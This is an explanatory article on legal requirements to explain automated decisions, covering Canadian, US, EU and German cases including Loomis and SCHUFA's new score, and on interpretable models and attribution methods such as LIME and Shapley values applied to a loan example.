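*Baker* did not set a standard for the quality of the reasons. In *Newfoundland Nurses* (2011), the Supreme Court held that poor reasons do not breach procedural fairness, although a complete absence of required reasons does. Quality matters later, when a court reviews whether the decision was reasonable. Under *Vavilov* (2019), that review starts from the reasons, which need not be perfect but must form a coherent chain of analysis and justify the decision in light of the facts and the law. A bare score would have trouble passing this test because it contains no chain of analysis.

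Canada's federal government issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It requires departments to tell people that an automated system will help decide their case, and to give them a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. Lang objects that the directive does not define "meaningful" and that nobody can explain some deep learning systems. Departments would have to avoid such systems or have an official decide each case again, which would waste much of the time the system saved.

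### From main factors to legal argument

Bibal and colleagues rank European legal requirements for explanation on a scale. The lowest four levels come from rules on private companies, and each requires more of the model to be explained than the one below it. Public authorities must also give the legal grounds for their decisions. Judges must do this and answer the parties' arguments, in as much detail as the case requires. The table's loan example and short assessments of models apply this scale to the municipal fund.

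| What the decision-maker must give | In the loan example | Can a model's output supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The main factors | Income and payment record | Yes, for most models |
| All the factors used | Income, payment record, length of residence, debt | Yes, but the list may run to thousands |
| How the factors combined in this decision | 22 + 20 + 10 + 28 = 80, against a cut-off of 100 | Yes for a readable model; for others, an approximation such as LIME |
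| The whole model | The full scorecard | Only if people can read the model |
| The facts and legal grounds (authorities) | The statutory test, and why this income and payment record fail it | Not from a score |
| Answers to the parties' arguments (courts) | A reply to the claim that somebody else missed the payment | Not from a score |

A US adverse action notice belongs at the bottom of this scale. The explanation that Germany's Federal Court of Justice expects from SCHUFA is closer to the third grade. The step up to legal grounds differs in kind, because no amount of detail about the scorecard will tell the reader what the statutory test is. In *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the design of machine learning algorithms, which do not handle legal grounds and arguments directly.

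Researchers had already tried to fill the upper grades by training models on legal texts. A 2017 neural network predicted the charge in a criminal case and the articles of law that supported it. Another, from 2018, took the facts and a charge that a separate model had chosen, and wrote a court's reasoning for that charge. Language models can now draft such text far more fluently.

Bibal and colleagues think the law probably requires this sort of explanation, a train of thought that makes sense of the decision even if it does not describe the mathematics. That standard seems too lenient for the 2018 system, which generated reasons for a result that another model had already produced. Bibal and colleagues themselves cite a Belgian statute that requires an authority's reasons to reflect its real motives.

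### A risk score in a criminal sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares an offender with a group in its data and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

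Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process. He objected that he could not check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took account of his sex. His expert witness said that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared offenders with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court rejected the challenge but limited how judges may use the tool. A score cannot be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, judges must also see written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates black offenders as high risk.

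Under Wisconsin law a sentence needs "an explained judicial reasoning process", and the court found one in Loomis's case because the judge had given independent grounds. The judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis therefore received adequate reasons for his sentence but no explanation of his score. This solution is a little awkward, because it makes a secret score safest to use when it doesn't affect the sentence, and a defendant can hardly disprove a judge's statement that it had no effect.

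### Scores that could cost teachers their jobs

Houston's school district used software called EVAAS, from the SAS Institute, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. According to Education Week (2017), these estimates were a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011 to 2016, and the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. Ravitch (2017) reports in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley reviews the court decision slamming VAM* that the district dismissed 221 teachers in one year over their scores.

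The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. Texas law entitles a teacher facing dismissal to hear the evidence in enough detail to be able to show any mistake in the decision. But Courthouse News explains that SAS treated its algorithm as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers, so neither could check the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss the claim that the district's use of algorithmic performance scores denied teachers a fair procedure. The parties settled that October, before a final judgment. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended firings based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's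 standards.

A refusal to dismiss a claim is weaker authority than a final ruling, but the case shows why a list of main factors may not be enough. A teacher who learns that "pupils' test results" lowered their score still cannot find a wrong figure or a faulty calculation. Loomis could at least dispute the other grounds for his sentence, whereas the teachers' scores were an important part of the evidence and nobody at the district could verify them.

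### Screening air passengers

An EU directive requires member states to screen the booking data of air passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. A national unit compares the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance. If the computer finds a match, an employee must review it before passing it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, challenged Belgium's use of the system, and the country's Constitutional Court asked whether the directive was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection.

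The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive on 21 June 2022 (C-817/19), but only by reading it narrowly. Because the criteria must be "pre-determined", the units may not use machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger. The employee's review could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy.

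The judgment also divides the duty to explain into two stages. While handling the case, the authorities need not reveal the criteria, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. The court's 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet's trade secrets follows a similar pattern.

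The scope of the ban is debatable (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A neural network that nobody retrains after its release does not change its own weights, so the wording about self-learning systems may not cover it, but the court's concern about opacity would still apply. Neither the wording nor the concern would apply to the loan scorecard, provided the lender fixed the points in advance.

### When the model only advises an official

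In many cases an official signs the decision and the model only supplies a score or a draft. Olsen and colleagues argue that the official's own reasons are then enough. The law has never required a description of the neurons in a caseworker's brain, they say, so it should not require a description of the calculations inside a model. They compare the official to a translator who starts from a Google Translate draft and is judged on the quality of the finished text.

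The danger is that officials will simply approve whatever the model proposes. Fink warns of automation bias, the tendency to give a computer's suggestion too much authority and neglect other evidence, so that the real reason for a decision amounts to "because the machine said so". Lang fears that officials will invent reasons to fit the model's output, and thinks it may be better to tell people that the decision involved a system that cannot be explained.

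Olsen and colleagues reply that rubber-stamping does harm only if the model's drafts are worse than what officials would write. They propose an "administrative Turing test" to find out. In perhaps 10% of cases, a caseworker and the model would each draft a decision, and a second official would choose the more convincing one without knowing which the model wrote.

This would be a good check on the general quality of the drafts, but it would not show that the reasons in a particular letter are the true ones. By Olsen and colleagues' own account, Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful and to set out the grounds that actually led to the decision. An official who refuses a loan because of a score of 80, and then writes a paragraph about income, has not met that requirement, however convincing the paragraph. (People may rationalise their own decisions too, but that does not excuse an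 official from mentioning a score they knowingly followed.)

If a model drafts reasons that cite a statute and facts from the file, the official can check each line and then adopt the draft. If every line is correct, the reasons can support the decision on their own. A score from a secret or unreadable model gives the official no reasoning to check. The official can ignore the score and decide on the other evidence, which is roughly what the Wisconsin court thought had happened in Loomis's case. But if the score changed the outcome, the official's reasons are incomplete without some explanation of what the score was based on.

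A person who receives such a letter may not know that a score existed. Fink suggests making authorities explain how they considered other information and alternative outcomes. In France, when an authority uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone, that person can ask how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and what weights it applied to their case. However, the law exempts Parcoursup, the national university admissions system, from disclosing the weights, to keep the selection teams' deliberations secret.

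## Building a model that explains itself

A lender that must disclose how it weighted the facts can do so most easily with a model people can read. The scorecard in the example is one such model, and researchers have extended it in several ways. Most of the newer designs use a neural network for part of the computation and keep another part simple enough to show the applicant.

### Scorecards and rule lists

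Lenders usually train a scorecard by logistic regression. The training program looks for the weights that best predict the odds of repayment in the old loans:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x is a factor and each b is its weight. The lender then rescales the weights and rounds them to whole points. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repaying, a borrower with 100 points would have twice the odds of the applicant with 80.

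The applicant can see every number that went into the score, but not why the program assigned each weight, which depends partly on what else is on the scorecard. People who have lived at one address for a long time tend to be older. If older borrowers default less and the scorecard leaves out age, the program will give length of residence some of the points that age would have earned.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the lender applies in order. For example:

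1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if they earn more than €4,000 a month, approve.
3. Otherwise, if they have lived at their address for less than two years, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

The training program searches many possible rules for a short list that sorts the old loans well, usually with a penalty for each extra rule. The applicant sees only the rule that decided their case. This explanation is very short, but it can mislead because each rule applies only to people not covered by an earlier one. Someone refused under rule 3 would be told about their recent move, although a higher income would also have got them the loan.

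### One curve for each factor

In a plain logistic regression, each extra year at an address adds the same amount. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed weights with curves:

score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(payment record) + f₃(length of residence) + f₄(debt)

The training program fits each curve in turn to the errors left by the others, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. A penalty on jagged curves keeps it from fitting chance patterns in the old data. The applicant can find their value on each of the four graphs, read off the points and add them up.

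The old scorecard that Taylor described, with its 39, 30 and 27 points for length of residence, is in effect a GAM whose curve is a series of steps. A lender can require a curve only to rise or only to fall, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

A GAM of this kind assumes that debt counts the same at every income. If that is wrong, the lender can add a term for the pair, f₁₄(income, debt), and show it as a coloured map. The number of possible pairs rises from six with four factors to 66 with twelve, so adding more of these terms soon makes the model hard to read again.

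### Weights that vary with the case

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed letting the weights themselves differ from one person to the next. Their network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where x is the applicant's data, each h is a concept (a number for how strongly some characteristic is present) and each θ is the weight of that concept for this applicant. The list of concepts and weights is the explanation. The concepts can simply be the original factors. Each point for debt might then count 1.2 times for someone with a high income and 1.8 times for someone with a low one.

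A neural network calculates the weights, and without some constraint they could be meaningless. Suppose the network used all four factors in some opaque way to reach the applicant's 80 points. It could then set the weight of income to 80/22, or about 3.6, and the other three weights to zero. The sum would still be 80, but the explanation would attribute the score to income alone.

To prevent this, the training program minimises

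prediction error + λ × ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The first term inside the bars, ∇ₓf(x), is how fast the prediction changes when each fact about the applicant changes slightly. Jₕ(x) is how fast the concepts change, so θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) is the change to expect if the stated weights are right and stay constant. In the rigged example, one more point for debt would change the score even though debt has a weight of zero, and the program would count the mismatch as an error. λ sets how much this error matters compared with accuracy.

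In images, the original factors would be single pixels, so another network learns more useful concepts. It is trained to keep enough information to reconstruct the picture while using few concepts at a time. Nobody names the concepts in advance, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpreted each one by looking at the training pictures that activated it most strongly. They inferred that one concept in a model of handwritten digits stood for the diagonal strokes common in sevens.

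They also trained a model on data about COMPAS, the risk tool in Loomis's case, and compared two people who differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American. The model's explanations for the two people were more consistent with the penalty than without it.

The refused applicant would learn that debt had a weight of 1.8, but not why it had a lower weight for somebody else, because a deep network chose the weights. The penalty encourages the weights to match the model's behaviour but does not guarantee it, and it applies only to small changes in the input. A lender therefore could not safely use the weights to predict what would happen if the applicant paid off half their debts.

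### Resemblance to earlier cases

A prototype network explains a prediction by comparing the case with typical examples. In a 2018 design by Li and colleagues, the network learns a small set of prototypes and bases its prediction on how closely a new case resembles each of them. Training minimises the prediction error while keeping the prototypes close to real cases, so that people can understand them. A lender could tell an applicant that their file most resembled the files of two borrowers who defaulted.

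People find examples easy to grasp, but they may not know what makes the cases similar. The network compares cases in its internal representation, where two files might be close because of low income, a recent move or some mixture that nobody could name. Loomis objected that his score described a group rather than him, and a borrower refused a loan for resembling two strangers could make much the same objection.

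### Concepts with names

A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on concepts that people chose beforehand. The lender's staff label several thousand old files for concepts such as "regular income" and "rising debts". A network learns to predict those labels from raw material such as bank statements. A simple second model, perhaps a scorecard, then predicts repayment from the concepts alone, so what the network finds in the statements can affect the prediction only through those concepts.

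The applicant would see a value for each concept and the points it earned. If an applicant contested a decision, an employee who thought the network had misread the statements could correct the value for "regular income" and recalculate the score. The explanation would not show how the network derived each value from the statements.

A more serious weakness of the design is what researchers call leakage, in which the value of a concept carries information that its name does not mention. Suppose the scorecard multiplies "regular income" by 50. Two applicants have both received the same salary on the same day for years, but one has just moved house. If recent movers default more often, the network can improve the final prediction by giving the mover 0.6 for regular income and the other applicant 1.0. The mover then gets 30 points instead of 50, and the 20-point difference is as large as the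 shortfall in the example loan. The lender would then cite irregular income in its letter, when the real reason was the move. National origin could affect the score in the same way.

Leakage is most likely when the lender trains both parts together, because training then favors any concept value that improves the final result, even if it fits the label slightly less well. Training the network on the labels first and then leaving it unchanged prevents this, but information can still leak because the network's confidence will vary between files, and that variation may follow patterns in address or age. Rounding every concept to yes or no leaves less room for hidden information, though with dozens of concepts the pattern of answers can still carry some.

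The learned concepts in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's network carry the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree. Training favors concepts that hold enough information to rebuild the input, and people name them only afterwards, from a few examples. In all these models, the lender shows the final sum exactly as the model computes it. But the explanation is faithful only if the concepts mean what their names suggest, and the lender has to test that separately.

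### Selecting a passage before judging it

Some text classifiers first pick out the words they will use. In a 2016 system by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, one network selects a few passages, and another predicts the result from those passages only. The training program usually needs no examples of good selections. It rewards correct predictions and penalises selections that are long or scattered. A lender that used such a model on applicants' letters could show a refused applicant the passages that the second network had read.

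As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out, the method shows which part of the input the model used but not how. For example, the sentence "I changed jobs in March" might count against an applicant because of the new job or the date.

Information can leak here too, because the selecting network reads the whole letter and the two networks are trained together. Training could produce a code in which selecting the greeting means "refuse" and selecting the signature means "approve". The second network would then have read only the greeting, but the reasons for the refusal would be elsewhere in the letter.

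### The cost in accuracy

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees regarded accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable, and they considered a system that lacked either a liability, however transparent it was. Few lenders would therefore adopt a readable model that was much less accurate.

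Readable models may not have to be less accurate on loan data. In the 2025 Lending Club comparison, they did about as well as a black box. Evite and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of interpretable models in finance, some of which gave excellent results with little loss in performance. They still describe the most accurate models as typically the least transparent, and think readable ones may lose accuracy on complex data with very many factors.

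Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured how their penalty affected accuracy. On handwritten digits, their network classified 99.11% correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one they tried, so the error rate rose by nearly half, from 0.89% to 1.3%. On the COMPAS data, the self-explaining network was 82.02% accurate, against 78.54% for logistic regression. The labels in that data were the company's own risk scores, so the test measured how well the models imitated COMPAS, not how well they predicted crime. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the network was 78.56% accurate, which was normal for its size in 2018. Image models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a self-explaining network would lose today.

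Some of the accuracy of opaque models comes from the data lenders feed them. Evite and colleagues cite research on online lenders in which traces such as an applicant's email provider or operating system predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores. A lender could put "email provider" on a scorecard that anyone could read, but would find it hard to justify counting it.

### SCHUFA's old score

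SCHUFA, the German credit agency in several of the court cases, has moved from an opaque score to a readable one. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt?* (Blasek, 2025) describes its older scores, which date from 2016. There were six, for different industries, and they drew on more than 250 criteria. SCHUFA sorted the data into five types: earlier payment defaults, use of credit, credit activity in the past year, length of credit history, and general data, which could include date of birth and previous addresses.

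Consumers learned the general method, such as SCHUFA's use of logistic regression, but not which facts about them counted or how much. In Blasek's example, a person's free copy of their data showed a base score of 99.62%, and a paid report showed the industry scores, such as 9955 for banks and 9988 for mail-order companies. SCHUFA could withhold the formula, including the weights, because the Federal Court of Justice had treated it as a trade secret in 2014.

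SCHUFA says it currently uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It does not say which scores use which method. According to SCHUFA, outside experts have confirmed that the methods are scientifically sound, and the data protection authority has seen them. This may reassure the public, but it gives borrowers who are refused credit no information they can check.

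### Twelve criteria and 999 points

SCHUFA introduced the new score on 17 March 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score, and SCHUFA says that people can recalculate it from their own data without any knowledge of statistics. They can see the data and the score free of charge in an online account. SCHUFA has published the scales for these eight criteria:

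| Criterion | Points | Who gets full points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | People with none on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | People with none |
| Enquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | People with none or one |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | People who have lived there for 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | People who have had it for 15 years or more |
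| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | People who have had it for 20 years or more |
| Property loan | 0 or 55 | People who have or guarantee one |
| Identity check | 0 or 38 | People whose identity a bank or other company has checked |

The other four concern borrowing. Expatica lists up to 66 points for instalment loans taken out in the past year, 61 for the longest remaining loan term and 19 for credit status. Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update* lists another 36 for the newest credit line, which brings the total to 999.

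The scale starts at 100 because everyone who gets a score has at least 100 points for payment defaults. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100 points, which rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two. While a default is outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies about the default instead. An enquiry by a debt collector also lowers the score for 12 months, but SCHUFA's description of the criterion does not include the number of points.

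The scales let anyone compare the criteria, which nobody could do with the old score. A person who moves house after 20 years immediately loses 94 points. Someone who settled a default two years ago scores 112 points lower than someone who never had one, so moving house can hurt a score almost as much. The mover gets 55 points back if they bought the new home with their first mortgage.

SCHUFA also now counts several enquiries within 28 days as one, and says that the weight of enquiries has fallen from 40% in the old bank score to about 20%. Blasek finds it odd that someone who opens three accounts or cards within 28 days keeps 82 points, while someone who spreads them over three months gets none.

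People who look up their points get an accurate explanation of the new score, but they may still not learn why a lender refused them, because the lender may have used an older score. When SCHUFA launched the new score, about a quarter of the companies that had bought its industry scores were using it. SCHUFA expected about half to do so by the end of 2026. It will supply the old scores until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching.

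### What consumers complained about

The consumer federation vzbv reviewed cases that people brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers write up such cases because they are striking, so the review can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas reports, suggest that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9% rose and 8% fell, most often from "excellent" to "good". If those shares applied to all 68 million people in its files, more than five million would have dropped a class without doing anything differently.

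Several people in the review were among them. One man said that he had over €300,000 available and no debts, but had scored only 695. The published criteria help explain this, because none of them covers savings or income. Others had asked SCHUFA why their score had changed and received general information or no reply. One consumer wanted to correct the recorded age of his address. He might not have known that the date mattered without the new score, but SCHUFA would correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and did not tell him where the wrong date came from.

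Many people who complained accepted the calculation but objected to the criteria. They asked why they should lose points for switching to a cheaper bank or for never having needed a credit card, and one asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

A 22-year-old complained that the score penalised him for being young. Blasek credits SCHUFA with dropping age and address from its criteria, so living in a rich district no longer helps. But three of the new criteria, worth 244 points together, reward people for how long they have had an address, a credit card or a bank contract, and no 22-year-old can have held a credit card for 15 years. Because the new score is readable, people can see that age could still affect it indirectly, which would have been almost impossible to see among 250 secret criteria.

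Germany's ban on address data in some scores raises a similar doubt about the age of the address. SCHUFA could argue, though, that the ban concerns where people live, not how long they have lived there.

SCHUFA gives reasons for its criteria, but they are thin. Its argument for counting property loans is that banks check these borrowers especially carefully and that the borrowers usually have stable finances. For the age of the address, it cites only a statistical pattern, that people who have lived somewhere for a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. It doesn't publish the size of the difference or whether it remains among people of the same age. Blasek asks whether consumers are getting one black box in place of another.

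The refused applicant can see from the lender's scorecard that they earned 10 of the 25 points available for length of residence, and that the other 15 would still have left them five short of the loan. The scorecard does not show why a long stay should earn any points. To find that out, they would need evidence that recent movers default more often than other borrowers with the same income, debts and payment record.

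## Dividing a decision among its factors after training

A lender that scores applicants with a neural network, or with the boosted decision trees that SCHUFA says it uses for some scores, has no table of points to send them. An analyst can instead rerun the model with some of a refused applicant's facts changed and use the results to calculate an attribution for each factor. A US lender could then list the factors that lowered the score most as the principal reasons in its notice.

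### A simple formula for one applicant

LIME fits a simple formula to a model's scores for altered copies of one applicant's file. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for models that are too complicated to describe in full, because a simple formula can imitate such a model fairly well if it only has to be right about cases close to one applicant. The analyst therefore gives more weight to copies that are more like the real file, then fits a formula that adds up a few factors and matches the model's scores as closely as possible, especially for the copies with the most weight.

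In symbols, the analyst looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the lender's model, x is the applicant's file, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy in a simplified form, such as a list of the facts the analyst left unchanged. D is the distance between the copy and the real file, and σ sets how fast the weight πₓ falls with distance. If σ is 20, a copy at distance 10 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 40 has a weight of 0.02. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out any formula with more than a chosen number of words.

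LIME can expose faults that an accuracy test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of the held-back messages correctly, but LIME showed that in one case the model had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

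Refused loans are harder to explain this way, because the nearest approval may be far away. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, points out that a formula fitted around the refused applicant may not hold for an applicant the lender would accept. Suppose each extra €100 of monthly income adds one point to an applicant's score, up to a limit of ten points. LIME would correctly report one point per €100. An applicant 20 points short would conclude that an extra €2,000 a month would get them the loan, but it would add only ten of the points they need.

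The formula can also be wrong close to the applicant if the model's score bends sharply there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest measuring how badly the formula fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. A lender that used LIME for its notices would be wise to do so.

### Averaging over every order

Most lenders that use attributions to explain refusals compare the applicant with somebody else. The usual method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something together might divide it. In a credit model, the factors are the players, and the earnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the other person's.

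The analyst starts with a reference applicant and swaps in the refused applicant's facts one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The effect of a fact can depend on which others are already in place, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. With four factors there are 24 orders. The average for factor j is its Shapley value:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

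The sum runs over every group S of factors other than j, n is the number of factors, and v(S) is the model's score given the refused applicant's facts only for the factors in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j.

Four factors make 16 groups, so the analyst needs 16 scores for each reference applicant, and each extra factor doubles that number. Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 factors, or roughly a million scores for each reference applicant. With more factors, an analyst can sample some of the orders or treat related factors as one.

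Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out the properties, or axioms, that make this way of dividing the score attractive:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the whole difference. If the reference scores 101 and the applicant 80, they total −21.
- **Dummy:** a factor that never affects the score gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** if the model treats two factors identically, and they have equal values in the applicant's file and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.
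- **Linearity:** if the lender adds the scores of two models, the attributions add up in the same way.

Shapley values are the only division that has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on a similar theorem. One of the theorem's conditions, consistency, means that if a lender changes its model so that a factor contributes more, whichever other factors are included, that factor's attribution can't go down.

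Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values if the analyst weights the copies differently. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all the applicant's facts, but for Shapley values, copies that keep hardly any must count as much. With four factors, a copy that keeps one fact or three has twice the weight of a copy that keeps two. LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee showed that these weights can break consistency or produce attributions that don't add up to the score.

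Some people have given these proofs too much weight. Merrick and Taly (2019) report in *The Explanation Game* that some researchers speculated that Shapley values might be the only attributions that comply with the GDPR. Case law since then points the other way. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that a company might only need to say how far different data would have changed the result. The theorem also gives one answer for each definition of v(S), and there are several definitions. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the results differ so much that the uniqueness proof is meaningless as a reason for preferring any of them.

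### Filling in the missing facts

To calculate v(S), the analyst needs a score based on only some of the applicant's facts, and most models cannot run with a blank where the income should be. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular ways of filling the blank:

- **Baseline:** use the income of one chosen reference applicant.
- **Marginal:** use the incomes of everyone in a reference group, one after another, and average the scores.
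- **Conditional:** do the same, but only with people who match the applicant on the facts already in place.

Merrick and Taly show with a small example how much depends on this. A removals firm uses a model to decide whom to hire, and knows only whether each candidate is male and whether they lift well. Half the candidates are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One version of the model hires all the men and no women, and another hires only the men who lift well. The attributions below are for a man who lifts well, whom both versions would hire. In the last row, every combination of the two facts has equal weight, however rare it is.

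| How the analyst fills in missing facts | Hires all men: male | Hires all men: lifting | Hires men who lift: male | Hires men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Every combination equally | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The conditional method gives lifting half the credit even when the model hires all men and ignores lifting. Everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so knowing that a candidate lifts well raises the expected score from 0.9 to 1. A firm could use this result to make a model that uses only sex appear to consider ability. The marginal method avoids that mistake. But when the model requires a candidate to be male and to lift well, the marginal method gives sex only a tenth of the credit, because 90% of the candidates are men and being male hardly distinguishes a candidate. The attributions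 for a successful man therefore barely show that the model would never hire a woman.

The conditional method also has a problem with exact figures such as income in euros. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if nobody else shares any of the applicant's values, the applicant is the only match at every step. Whichever factor comes first then takes the whole difference, so averaged over all the orders, every factor gets the same share. If the group's average were 116 and the applicant scored 80, each of the four factors would get −9, however the model used them. Analysts avoid this by estimating what similar people would look like, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does with a pretrained model, but that estimate can also be wrong.

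Supporters of the conditional method object, with good reason, that the other two methods run the model on people who could not exist. *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, warns that a model's scores mean little for combinations of facts absent from its training data. On a credit file, for example, the share of a card limit used must equal the balance divided by the limit. If an analyst swaps in the reference applicant's balance and changes nothing else, the share no longer matches the balance and the limit.

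For a US adverse action notice, the baseline and marginal methods still seem better. The notice must give factors that the lender scored, and the conditional method can put weight on a factor that the model ignores. The analyst can avoid the impossible files by swapping balance, limit and usage together.

It would help if lenders said whether they used the conditional or the marginal method, because "SHAP" can mean either. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional method, but to make it easier to compute they suggested assuming that the factors are independent, which turns it into the marginal method. Two lenders could both truthfully tell a regulator that they use SHAP and still get different reasons from the same model.

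### The refused loan against two groups

US rules leave the choice of reference group largely to the lender. The CFPB's comment 9(b)(2)-5 on Regulation B describes two ways of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either method.

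Suppose the example lender has worked out both averages for its scorecard:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 22 | 25 | 3 | 40 | 18 |
| Payment record | 20 | 38 | 18 | 32 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 20 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Level of debt | 28 | 18 | −10 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 80 | 101 | 21 | 116 | 36 |

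Compared with people who barely qualified for a loan, the applicant's main problem is the payment record, since the applicant has nearly the same income and less debt. Compared with all applicants, the main problem is income, because many of them earn far more than anyone needs to pass. The scorecard, the applicant and the decision are the same in both comparisons, yet the lender could put either reason first and comply with the comment.

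These shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed. On a scorecard, the points for one factor don't depend on the others, so v(S) is the applicant's own points for the factors in S plus the group's average points for the rest. When the analyst swaps in the applicant's payment record, 20 points replace the group's 38. The score falls by 18, and it does so whether income, residence and debt have already been swapped or not:

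v(S ∪ {payment record}) − v(S) = 20 − 38 = −18

All 24 orders give the same number, so −18 is also the average. In the same way, income gets −3, length of residence −10 and debt +10, and the four values add up to 80 − 101 = −21. Against all applicants, the values are −18 for income and −12, −4 and −2 for the other three factors. The CFPB's two methods are therefore the same Shapley calculation with different reference groups. This holds for the baseline and marginal methods, but the conditional method would generally divide the points differently if, say, people with poor payment records also tended to earn less. The axioms don't help the lender choose between the groups, because both sets of numbers satisfy all of them.

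The choice of group matters most when the lender gives few reasons. If it lists two, the applicant reads either "payment record, length of residence" or "income, payment record". Length of residence is the factor that might stand in for national origin, and an applicant who received the second list would not learn that it had counted. The comment does not require the lender to choose a group before seeing the results. Another comment forbids leaving out a principal reason, but this offers little protection when the choice of group determines which reasons are principal.

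*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the analyst should choose the comparison group to suit the question. Someone who asks "why was I refused?" presumably wants to know what separated them from people who were accepted, so the comparison with applicants just above the pass mark fits better. It is also more useful here, because an applicant told that income was the problem might look for a better-paid job, even though people with almost the same income are getting loans.

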